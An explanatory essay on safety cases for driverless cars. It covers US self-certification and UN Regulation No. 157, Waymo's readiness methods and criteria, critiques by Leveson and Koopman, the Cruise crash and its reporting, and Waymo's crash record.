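# Published safety cases for driverless cars, their critics, and the comparison with AI laboratories' safety frameworks

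## How driverless cars are approved, and what a safety case is

A driverless car carries passengers or goods on public roads with no human driver. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, sells taxi rides in such cars in several American cities. In the United States, the company itself mostly decides whether its cars are safe enough to run without a human driver, while in Europe and Japan a public authority has to agree first. Engineers set out the grounds for the decision in a document called a safety case, and Waymo has published papers on how it builds its own. AI laboratories publish safety frameworks, which look similar at first sight. These state which dangerous capabilities a laboratory tests for and what safeguards it then requires of itself. Whether safety cases for cars are a useful guide for AI laboratories depends a good deal on how they work in detail.

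### The driving task and its limits

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering association. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) uses SAE's definition of an automated driving system as the hardware and software that can together do the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, braking, watching the road, responding to other road users, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

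SAE sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must stay ready to take over when it signals. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over. If a part fails or the weather turns bad, the system must handle the problem by itself, for example by pulling over. Waymo's cars are Level 4. Its staff can send a car information or directions remotely, but the system does all of the driving.

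A Level 4 system works only inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours its makers designed it for. (A Level 5 system would have no such limits.) A claim that a Level 4 car is safe therefore makes sense only if it specifies the conditions. Evidence that the car is safe on certain streets of Phoenix in dry weather is of rather little use for judging whether it is safe in Boston in the snow.

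### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), a later Waymo paper, takes this definition from UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products.

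People tend to overlook the argument in a safety case. A company might claim that its car will stop for pedestrians at unlit crossings, and offer as evidence the results of night-time trials on a closed course and some thousands of simulated crossings. Those results do not support the claim by themselves, so a sceptic could accept all of them and still reject the case. The company also has to explain why the trials resemble the crossings the car will encounter, why the simulator reproduces what the sensors register in the dark, and why results from last month's software still hold for this month's.

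The use of safety cases owes much to industries that had suffered disasters, above all offshore oil. In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the disaster recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator.

The UL 4600 standard brought safety cases to autonomous vehicles. Underwriters Laboratories, a standards and testing organisation, wrote it with the firm Edge Case Research. It lists what a safety case should cover, but does not tell a maker how to design the car or which safety methods to use. This leaves room for new technology, but it also means two companies can follow the standard and produce cases that an outsider would struggle to compare.

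### Absence of unreasonable risk

Every safety case needs a top-level claim, and in the car industry that claim is "absence of unreasonable risk". The wording allows for the risk that driving always carries. Favarò and colleagues set out the definitions behind it, which come from ISO, the international standards body. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is what remains after the safety measures are in place. Risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context under "valid societal moral concepts". An acceptance criterion is a stated test that the residual risk must pass, and a target is the value that a measurement must reach before the maker can argue that the car has passed. For example, a company might adopt the criterion that its cars injure people no more often than human drivers do on the same streets, and set a particular rate of injury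 crashes per million miles as its target.

None of this sets a limit on acceptable risk. ISO's wording leaves that limit to society, which has not written one down, so the company that drafts the acceptance criterion usually picks the number.

Two ISO standards cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as the failure of a brake actuator, the device that applies the brakes, while the car is moving. The usual remedy is a backup, and Webb and colleagues report that Waymo specifies redundant braking and steering actuators in the vehicles it buys. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (for "safety of the intended functionality"), deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, with a working camera facing low sun, the software might mistake a pale lorry for sky. A second identical camera would probably not help, since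 it would record the same scene and the software would make the same mistake. SOTIF hazards are also harder to list in advance, because they come from the variety of situations a car can meet rather than from a finite set of parts.

### Why test miles cannot settle the matter

Driving a car a long way and counting the deaths is not a workable test of its safety before launch, because of the distance required. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was below a given benchmark.

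If the benchmark is r deaths per mile, a fleet with exactly that death rate has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of driving n miles without a death, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is very small. Claiming with 95% confidence that a fleet's true rate is below r requires enough death-free miles for this chance to fall to 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the fleet needs about 3/r miles.

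In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take around 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the lower bound, since it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of the same driving, to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%. Injury rates are easier to test because injuries are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the 3/r rule gives roughly 4 million failure-free miles, which a company could drive.

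Waymo's early record was tiny by comparison. By September 2020 its cars had covered 74,000 miles with no human driver, according to Webb and colleagues, and the company was already carrying passengers that way in Phoenix. Even with no deaths in 74,000 miles, the formula shows with 95% confidence only that the death rate was below about 4,000 per 100 million miles, some 3,700 times the human rate. So few miles provide almost no evidence about deaths either way, so the high limit doesn't suggest that the cars were dangerous. Waymo also had more than 20 million self-driving miles in total, but on nearly all of them a trained operator sat in the car, ready to take over.

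The formula also favors developers by assuming that every mile is driven by the same car in the same conditions, although developers keep changing the software and moving into new places. The human benchmark is rough too, because it averages over all American roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles. Excluding motorcycles lowers the human death rate and raises the required mileage.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that driverless cars were safe in terms of deaths and injuries, and that some uncertainty might remain even with better methods. A company that wants to launch therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as simulation, closed-course trials, component tests and hazard analysis, and on an argument connecting that evidence to what will happen on the street. The developer has to set out this evidence and argument in its safety case.

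### Self-certification in the United States

American law does not require anyone to read a safety case before the car goes on sale. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal authority approves it first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls.

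The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, windscreen wipers, defrosters and tyre labels, and include no test of driving ability. That made sense when every driver was a person whom a state had examined and licensed. Now a company can put an automated driving system into an otherwise compliant car without any federal test of how well the system drives. States can add their own conditions, and California, for example, requires permits.

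NHTSA does rule in advance on vehicles that cannot meet the equipment standards, typically because they have no steering wheel or pedals. Their makers must apply for an exemption. In July 2026, the agency allowed Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 such vehicles a year for two years (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*).

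For everything else, the system depends on finding problems once cars are on the road. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which can follow up with questions, an investigation or a recall. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency's contacts with companies between June 2025 and July 2026 helped open seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Those figures cover driver-assistance systems as well as automated driving systems. This process clearly has some effect, but it starts only after something has gone wrong on a public road, which is one reason critics object to self-certification.

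As of September 2026, no US federal standard tested the driving competence of automated vehicles, although work on such standards had begun. In March NHTSA announced the start of a rulemaking on performance requirements for automated driving systems. In July it added a three-year, $5 million programme to gather data for what it calls the "first-ever AV performance standards". On 3 September the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* still listed the first standards for the competence of automated vehicles as an objective.

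### Type approval and UN Regulation No. 157

Under type approval, the maker submits a vehicle type and its documents to an authority, a technical service tests it, and the maker can sell it only once the authority has approved it. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping systems, was the first international regulation to apply this procedure to an automated driving system in traffic. It dates from 24 June 2020 and came into force on 22 January 2021. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it, not including the United States.

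The regulation covers only Level 3 systems that, once the driver switches them on, keep the vehicle in its lane and control its speed without further input. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways. The system can prompt the driver to take over, and it must stop the car if the driver does not respond. The regulation does not cover robotaxis, and global rules for fully driverless vehicles followed only in June 2026.

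The first version of the regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h in a single lane, so RDW's *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority, describes the system as mainly a traffic-jam assistant. Kärkkäinen (2023), in *Älyliikenteen ja automaation ajankohtaiset*, a presentation from Finland's transport agency, describes how the regulation was expanded. It initially applied only to passenger cars, but an amendment of 22 June 2022 extended it to every class of motor vehicle. From 4 January 2023 the limit for cars and vans rose to 130 km/h, but any system working above 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes.

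Unlike the American standards, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for how the system drives. It forbids the system to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and an annex defines "preventable" numerically. In one of the annex's models, a driver sees the risk coming, needs 0.75 seconds to react and can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared. When another car cuts in, the system must avoid any collision that this driver could avoid, and any other collision counts as unpreventable.

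Track tests cannot cover every situation, so Annex 4 adds an audit of the maker's reasoning. The annex in effect requires a safety case, though it doesn't use the term. The maker must explain what the system does and where its operational design domain ends, and list the system's inputs and outputs. It must sign a statement that the system is free from unreasonable risks and support it with a hazard analysis, test plans, results and acceptance criteria. The hazard analysis must cover both failures and situations in which nothing has failed. The maker must also show that it has a working safety management system, monitors incidents on the road and reports critical ones to the authority. The authority keeps the main package of documents for at least ten years after production ends. The hazard analysis and its supporting data are confidential and stay with the maker, which lets inspectors examine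 them, for example at its engineering offices.

The authority then checks whether the argument is strong enough and whether the maker built what the documents describe. It does this by sampling, which includes examining selected hazards, testing selected functions on a track, observing the system in real traffic, and simulating a fault in at least one unit. Under the annex, it is not to test several simultaneous failures. Approval means that the authority considers the residual risk acceptable for the vehicle to enter service, but the maker remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

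Annex 4 also sets the benchmark that ISO leaves open, though not quite consistently. It defines unreasonable risk as risk higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". But it requires the maker to demonstrate only that the system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, overall and in each relevant scenario. Taken literally, that is an easier test, since manually driven vehicles include those driven by drunk, tired or distracted people.

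Annex 4 names ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448 (the preliminary version of SOTIF) only in the paragraph on auditors and assessors, who examine the maker's documents and must be competent to assess against both standards. The annex does not require the maker to comply with either standard, and the maker may use any suitable method of hazard analysis. The standards' influence is indirect but probably considerable. The annex's definitions of "functional safety" and "operational safety" follow the standards' division between parts that break and parts that work but are not good enough, and a maker who ignored the standards would have to defend its choices to assessors trained in them.

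## How Waymo decides a car is ready, and what its papers leave out

Waymo's robotaxis do not go through an audit like the European one. The company has described in three main papers how it decides whether each new version of its software is fit to carry passengers. The first, from 2020, is mostly about testing. The 2023 paper explains how Waymo turns test results into a safety argument, and a 2025 paper sets out the criteria for approval and who applies them. Together they describe the steps a software release goes through from the first simulations to the street, but they do not report how well it scored.

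### The tests behind a release

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* lists several changes that require a formal decision, including a software upgrade, a major hardware change, a significant expansion of the operational design domain, and taking the trained operator out of the car. Each decision covers one configuration of the system for one specific deployment.

Waymo gathers evidence on three layers of the system. The hardware layer is the vehicle, its brake and steering actuators, the sensors and the computers. Engineers can specify in advance what these must do and then check that they do it. For example, a car needs longer-range sensors for highways than for 25 mph streets, and if the main computer fails, a second one must be able to stop the car. The behavioural layer is the driving software. It has to respond to the many different things other people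 do, so Waymo measures how well it avoids crashes, completes trips and obeys traffic rules. The operations layer is the running of the fleet, including the staff who advise cars remotely and the on-call engineers who can restrict some or all of the cars at any hour.

Waymo tests the whole system in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Simulation is by far the fastest, covering millions of miles a day, but it is useful only if the simulated car brakes and steers like the real one, which Waymo checks on a closed course. Driving on public roads is slow and expensive, but it reveals situations that nobody thought to simulate.

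Waymo also combines simulation with road driving in what it calls simulated deployments. One version replays old driving logs with the new software in control. In the other, the new software drives on public roads with a trained operator aboard, and when the operator takes over, Waymo simulates what would have happened if the operator had not. Replaying logs covers many more miles, but the road version gives more believable results because the software did most of the driving.

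Before a launch, Waymo sets separate performance criteria for the release and evaluates it against each one. It then decides whether the release is ready using what Webb and colleagues call "sophisticated expert engineering and safety professional judgment", rather than a formula.

### From test results to an argument

In the 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues rework the three layers into three classes of hazard. Architectural hazards are built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by the placement of a sensor. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running a service, for example when an intruder gets into a car.

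For behavioural hazards, the paper proposes placing each acceptance criterion on five dimensions to see which risks the criteria together cover and which they miss. Several of the dimensions depend on the idea of a conflict, roughly a situation where somebody has to brake or swerve to avoid a crash. The table shows the dimensions and the part of each that Waymo's collision avoidance testing covers.

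| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Covered by collision avoidance testing |
|---|---|---|
| Severity potential | Minor to very serious harm | Low to potentially high severity, with weaker evidence at the high end |
| Conflict role | Conflicts the car starts and conflicts it responds to | Only conflicts it responds to |
| Behavioural capability | Obeying the rules, staying out of conflicts, and avoiding a collision once in a conflict | Only avoiding a collision |
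| Functionality status | Normal operation and operation with a fault | Only normal operation |
| Level of aggregation | Single events and overall rates | Overall results for groups of scenarios |

The last dimension matters because a fleet could have an excellent overall crash rate and still deal very badly with one situation, such as a child stepping out from behind a bus. Waymo therefore wants some criteria that apply to single events and some that apply to totals.

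A criterion can cover an area of risk and still rest on weak evidence. Waymo judges both the criteria and the evidence in what it calls a case credibility assessment. The top-down part covers whether each criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together support the claim that the car is safe. The bottom-up part covers how rigorous each test was and whether it included enough situations. Internal audits then check whether staff follow the written procedures.

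The safety case applies this to each test method through a template with two subclaims: that the acceptance criterion is reasonable, and that the method gives credible evidence that the car meets it. Favarò and colleagues illustrate the template with collision avoidance testing, but only in outline. Waymo's research papers supply much of the missing detail.

### A worked example: the attentive driver

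Collision avoidance testing puts the software into simulated emergencies caused by someone else and compares it with a model of a human driver. Waymo's model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it appears. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo used the test before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix.

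The model has no fixed reaction time. Its response time is a linear function of how long the surprising event takes to unfold:

T = a + br

Here r is the time between the start and end of the surprising event, and Waymo fits the line to data on real drivers who had their eyes on the road. The modelled driver reacts quickly to a pedestrian who darts out and more slowly to a car that drifts gradually out of its lane. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues argue in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that fixed reaction times, such as the 0.75 seconds in UN Regulation No. 157, can be poor predictions because people's reactions depend on how the situation develops.

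Waymo can make the test harder by lowering the parameter *a*, which makes the modelled driver quicker to respond. It uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, but Kusano and colleagues give neither number. The model then simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best outcome, although a real driver has to pick one.

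To pass, the software must do at least as well as the model on both the number of collisions and the number of serious injury events. A simulated crash counts as a serious injury event if the estimated probability of a serious injury is at least 5% for crashes between vehicles, 10% for most crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and 1.5% for crashes with child pedestrians. The software has to pass in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, and also for vehicles as a whole and for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole, so good results with turning cars cannot make up for bad results with pedestrians.

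Waymo's main argument for this criterion is that sober, attentive driving is what people mean by reasonable driving, and that no real driver manages it all the time. It also has some evidence that such a driver would be very safe. Scanlon and colleagues tested a model of this driver and Waymo's software in 16 conflicts taken from simulations of real fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. The model prevented 10 of the 16 crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software prevented 12 and reduced the risk by 93%.

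With only sixteen conflicts, a difference of two crashes is almost no evidence of which driver is better. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) describes the study's aim as examining a new method, which is fair. The 84% figure does support the narrower point that the benchmark is demanding.

A more serious limitation is that the model copies Waymo's own driving, including its speed, up to the moment of the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues do this on purpose, to isolate the emergency response. But if the software approached a crossing too fast, the modelled driver would start from the same excessive speed. The software could then pass by responding as well as the modelled driver, so a different test has to catch that mistake.

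The second subclaim, that the evidence is credible, depends first on the coverage of the test scenarios. Waymo built them from crash databases, recordings of ordinary driving and its own logs. For San Francisco and central Phoenix, it began with scenarios from suburban Chandler and looked for what was missing. Its cars were 50 times more likely to meet crowds of more than 20 pedestrians in San Francisco than in Chandler, so engineers added scenarios with pedestrians breaking out of a group into the road. They also added scenarios with scooter riders swerving out of a crosswalk and a person jumping from the back of a double-parked truck. The final set had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

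Waymo then compared the set with 419 simulated collisions from its road testing, in which an operator had taken over and the car had been responding to somebody else. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. Many of these involved vehicles pulling out of parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the set covered most of what happened and that the check is a useful way to find gaps. Both conclusions are true, but a quarter is a lot to miss after such a careful search, and the total of 13,000 is weak reassurance about rare situations. They do not report how many gaps the next round of road testing revealed, which would be useful to know.

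Credibility also depends on the simulator. Before each new driverless operation, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software, and requires the simulator to predict at least as many collisions as happen on the track. The car may hit its targets, so the method works only with soft ones, such as dummy pedestrians and cyclists. It can't directly check simulated crashes between vehicles, although conflicts with vehicles make up 52% of the scenarios.

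The software met the criterion for both collisions and serious injuries. In its public summary, Waymo (2022) describes the results as "comparable or better performance" than NIEON. Neither source gives the scores for the 35 groups, so readers can't tell whether the software passed easily or barely.

Kusano and colleagues do report that in one group of pedestrian scenarios, the new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The engineers found that it braked earlier and harder, whereas the old software had braked lightly and passed close by the pedestrian. They judged the new behaviour more cautious, and since the group still passed, they made no changes. That may well have been right, but it shows how much even a test with numerical pass marks depends on interpretation.

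The test leaves out conflicts that the car itself starts, for example by running a red light. It also leaves out sensor failures and collisions with a third vehicle after the car has swerved or stopped. Waymo picks scenarios that separate good drivers from bad ones and doesn't weight them by how often they occur, so the results cannot be turned into a crash rate. Waymo relies on other criteria to cover these gaps.

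### The twelve criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to review a release:

1. System safety: analysing hazards and reducing the risks they pose.
2. Cybersecurity: finding and fixing weaknesses that an attacker could use.
3. Verification and validation: checking that the system meets its written requirements.
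4. Collision avoidance testing: the comparison with an attentive driver.
5. Predicted collision risk: the expected crash rate compared with that of human drivers.
6. Impeded progress: how often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or holds up traffic.
7. Rules of the road: compliance with traffic law.
8. Vulnerable road users: behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists.
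9. High severity assessment: performance in situations that could cause serious injuries.
10. Conservative severity estimates: judging software bugs by the worst harm they could plausibly cause.
11. Risk management: tracking known problems until Waymo resolves them.
12. Field safety: monitoring the cars in service and acting on new problems.

Predicted collision risk comes closest to what most people would want to know. Waymo estimates collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a human benchmark adjusted for the setting. The estimate combines real and simulated collisions, using a method set out in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). The paper's data for 2019 cover 6.1 million miles of automated driving and 47 contacts, 18 of them real and 29 simulated. Because more than half the contacts were simulated, the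 rate depends heavily on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. Reviewers also consider how confident they are in the comparison and whether the release does worse than the previous one.

To check that its software follows traffic law, Waymo first translates the law into testable requirements. The software must reach minimum scores in groups of test scenarios. For the rules it treats as priorities, Waymo also compares the software's record with a target, such as a number of events per mile. Unless the target is zero, Waymo is accepting some rate of violations. The public has an interest in knowing that rate, even though some violations are probably unavoidable and human drivers often break traffic rules too.

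The field safety criterion applies after launch. Employees, passengers, suppliers and members of the public can report problems, and Waymo can suspend part or all of the service in response. If the maker of the base vehicle announces a recall, for example, a committee decides whether to restrict the cars until a repair is available. Waymo also reviews how well the monitoring programme is working, so the criterion partly measures the company itself.

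### Who approves the release

Each method has an owner, who recommends performance targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then makes the decision. In 2020, Waymo described the board as executives from its safety, engineering and product teams.

Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax them for a release that is performing poorly. But the same three tiers also set the targets. The owners recommend them, the committee formalises them and the board approves them.

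The board can approve a release with limits. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. For example, if Waymo is less sure how the software handles heavy rain, the board can allow fewer miles in a city where heavy rain is more common.

The mileage cap is meant to limit expected harm, which equals the rate of harm multiplied by the distance driven. Suppose a release would cause one serious crash every two million miles. A fleet limited to 200,000 miles would cause 0.1 such crashes on average, and a fleet driving 20 million miles would cause ten. The cap is a sensible precaution when the rate is uncertain, but it doesn't reduce a passenger's risk per mile.

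Waymo combines the twelve results qualitatively because, Favarò and colleagues write, a fully quantitative total of such different risks is not currently achievable. No criterion outranks the others, and none has a formal veto. They add that a single event can still block a launch or restrict a service, and that both have happened. In 2023, Waymo had written that a failure to meet its targets would delay approval. That is compatible with the lack of a formal veto if Waymo can eventually grant approval with a target still unmet, but neither paper explains when that could happen.

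A decent argument for judgment is that a rigid rule could make Waymo hold back a release over a trivial failure, or approve one that passes every test despite a worrying pattern across several. But when the decision rests on judgment, outsiders could have all twelve results and still not know whether Waymo had followed its own procedure.

### What Waymo has not published

Waymo is fairly open about what its papers leave out. Favarò and colleagues state that the 2023 publication is "a methods paper, not a results paper" and not the safety case itself. They say of the 2025 paper that "targets and quantitative benchmarks are not included". They argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measurements to use. The 2020 paper describes the specific scenarios and metrics for collision avoidance testing as proprietary. Waymo later published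 some of this, including the general design of the NIEON test, and its other papers explain how it derives some of its human benchmarks.

Waymo has not published the targets, the scores or the completed argument, which outsiders would need to check its decision. Publishing some of this might help competitors, and a detailed list of weaknesses could help attackers. It is harder to see how publishing an overall target for injury crashes would help either. Apart from an outside audit in 2025 and the cars' record on the road, the public has only Waymo's own account to rely on.

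Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, has published its Safety Case Framework online as a tree of claims. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The five claims below it are that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Uber's self-driving unit published a framework with the same five headings before Aurora acquired the unit. Aurora began driverless truck runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, after announcing that it had completed its safety case for them. Its public tree shows more of the argument's structure than Waymo's blank template does, but Waymo has revealed more about its test methods and how it decides whether a car is ready. Neither company has published the full evidence for its claims.

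### Leveson's objection

Even a complete safety case might not be reliable. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Her page *Nancy's White Papers* includes a July 2020 paper on the limitations of safety assurance. One of her main objections is confirmation bias: people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), a blog post about a talk she gave in July 2020, records her view that trying to prove safety through hazard analysis is futile. She would rather use the analysis to find dangers early and design them out.

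In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject the claim that companies always write them at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection that deserves attention.

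Waymo responds to Leveson by name in the 2023 paper. Its template has a column for the limitations of each argument and another for counter-arguments, where the writers must state clear alternatives and explain why they rejected them. The safety experts who write the case do not develop or run the test methods. The owners of those methods check the descriptions for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

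These precautions are useful, and separating the writers from the test owners is probably the most valuable. But the column for counter-arguments records objections that Waymo has already dismissed, which is a weaker check than asking a hostile expert to look for a flaw that would stop the launch. The reviewers also all work for Waymo. Waymo has not published the completed columns, so outsiders cannot judge how much serious criticism they contain or how well its answer to Leveson works in practice.

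## Criticism of self-certification, the road record and the rules of 2026

In April 2021, Waymo proposed a phased plan for regulating automated driving systems in the United States. In the first phase, as Favarò and colleagues summarise it, each manufacturer would write a detailed safety case and certify it itself. Waymo was responding to NHTSA, which had asked for advice in December 2020. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) sought a way to "objectively define, assess, and manage" the systems' safety while leaving room for innovation.

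Favarò and colleagues argue that safety cases suit new technologies, where regulators and the public have yet to agree on what to expect. The proposal also fits American law, since manufacturers already certify their vehicles' equipment. It would improve on the current federal rules, which don't require companies to write a safety case.

In a submission to the Australian government, Waymo (2024) recommended stricter rules, under which one expert federal regulator could approve or reject a driverless system on the basis of its safety case. It argued that this would build public trust and give companies certainty. So Waymo doesn't object in principle to an outside regulator deciding, and the existing American system probably explains much of its proposal for the United States.

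### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and UL 4600's main author, has criticised the American system for years. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he urged Congress to make companies follow their own industry's standards, including ISO 26262, SOTIF, UL 4600 and standards on cybersecurity and road testing.

Under this plan, companies would still certify themselves, so the disagreement with Waymo is about what they certify. A company that certifies its own safety case is measured mostly against criteria it chose, whereas a published standard gives a regulator or a court external criteria to check against.

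Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call it remarkable that American carmakers, unlike companies in other life-critical industries, do not have to follow their own industry's safety standards. They reject the industry's usual objection that standards stifle innovation, because these standards require hazard analysis and don't dictate the technology. That is a good answer, but following a standard that leaves so much open also proves less about a company.

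Koopman also doubts that company reviewers are independent enough. ISO 26262 grades independence by the reviewer's organizational separation from the people who did the work, and the highest grade requires a separate department. *Independence and Safety* points out that such a reviewer may still hold stock options that become worthless if the launch is late. Koopman's definition requires reviewers to be technically competent and to have no substantive incentive to reach a particular answer. A negative assessment should also be able to stop the release.

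Waymo meets only part of this test. Its Safety Board can stop a release, but the people who review the safety case all work for Waymo, and the executives on the board presumably have a stake in launching on time.

The most debated objection concerns averages. Koopman and Widen accept that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers overall, but they don't think this is enough. They argue that a car that runs a red light and kills someone has driven negligently, even if the fleet has saved lives elsewhere. In their words, someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They also object to moving risk onto vulnerable people. For example, total deaths could fall because fewer passengers died, even though more pedestrians were killed.

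One objection is that more people would die if companies held back cars that were safer on average. When a reader put this to Koopman in an online discussion, he conceded that judging robotaxis incident by incident may not be optimal on purely utilitarian grounds, but said that society will demand it. His position therefore rests partly on a prediction about public opinion, which is easier to defend than the claim that a net saving of lives is not worth having. The argument about negligence is stronger where a company could fix the fault cheaply, because it could then do so without giving up the lives saved.

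### Cruise

Self-certification also relies on companies being frank with regulators after a crash. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was not.

Before this, Cruise had published a 2022 safety report describing its safety management system and how it decided when to launch. In April 2023 it also announced that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions over their first million driverless miles. But it had not published a complete safety case with the evidence behind it.

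On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The staff played a video of the crash, but connection problems interfered with it, and they did not mention the dragging. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

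Cruise commissioned two outside reports and published them in January 2024. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive them. The engineering firm Exponent traced the software's mistake and concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

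Pulling over is normally the safe response when something goes wrong, so analysts could easily treat it as a remedy and overlook its dangers. Koopman and Widen recommend analysing the harm that such manoeuvres can cause. The case also supports Koopman's prediction about public opinion, because a favourable average did little to protect Cruise after one terrible crash. However, the company's lack of candour probably did as much damage as the crash.

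### The TÜV SÜD audit

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes.

TÜV SÜD reviewed how Waymo writes the claims in its safety case, finds evidence for them and manages the process, and interviewed employees to check that they followed the written policies. It found that the safety case programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard on the structure of safety cases, and guidance from an industry consortium. Auditors also spent several days watching remote assistance staff at work and found that the remote assistance programme followed industry best practice.

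TÜV SÜD's audit partly answers the complaint that only Waymo checks Waymo, but it covered the management of the safety case and did not test the case's main claim, that the cars are safe enough. A company could run an excellent process and still set its safety target too low. Waymo's announcement summarises the results but does not include the auditor's report, so outsiders cannot see what problems the auditors found or how they chose what to examine.

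### The crash record

The best evidence that Waymo's cars are safe is their crash record on public roads. In a 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They took Waymo's crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For the human benchmark, they used police crash records and mileage data, adjusted for where Waymo drives and for injury crashes not reported to the police.

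Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare, but even a 39% reduction would be large. The cars also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which is fairly strong evidence against the worry that they protect their passengers at pedestrians' expense.

Waymo's more recent figures are similar. Its chief safety officer told the Senate in February 2026 that Waymo's cars had "10 times fewer serious injury or worse crashes" than human drivers over the same distance in the same conditions (Shepardson, 2026, *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China*).

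Koopman calls Waymo's claims overstated. Much of the detailed criticism concerns the human benchmark. Koopman and Widen note that the average human drives an older car with fewer safety features, and that the average includes drunk drivers. They describe a hypothetical fleet whose entire safety advantage comes from automatic emergency braking, while its software drives slightly worse than a human would in the same vehicle. Road type also matters, since the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest.

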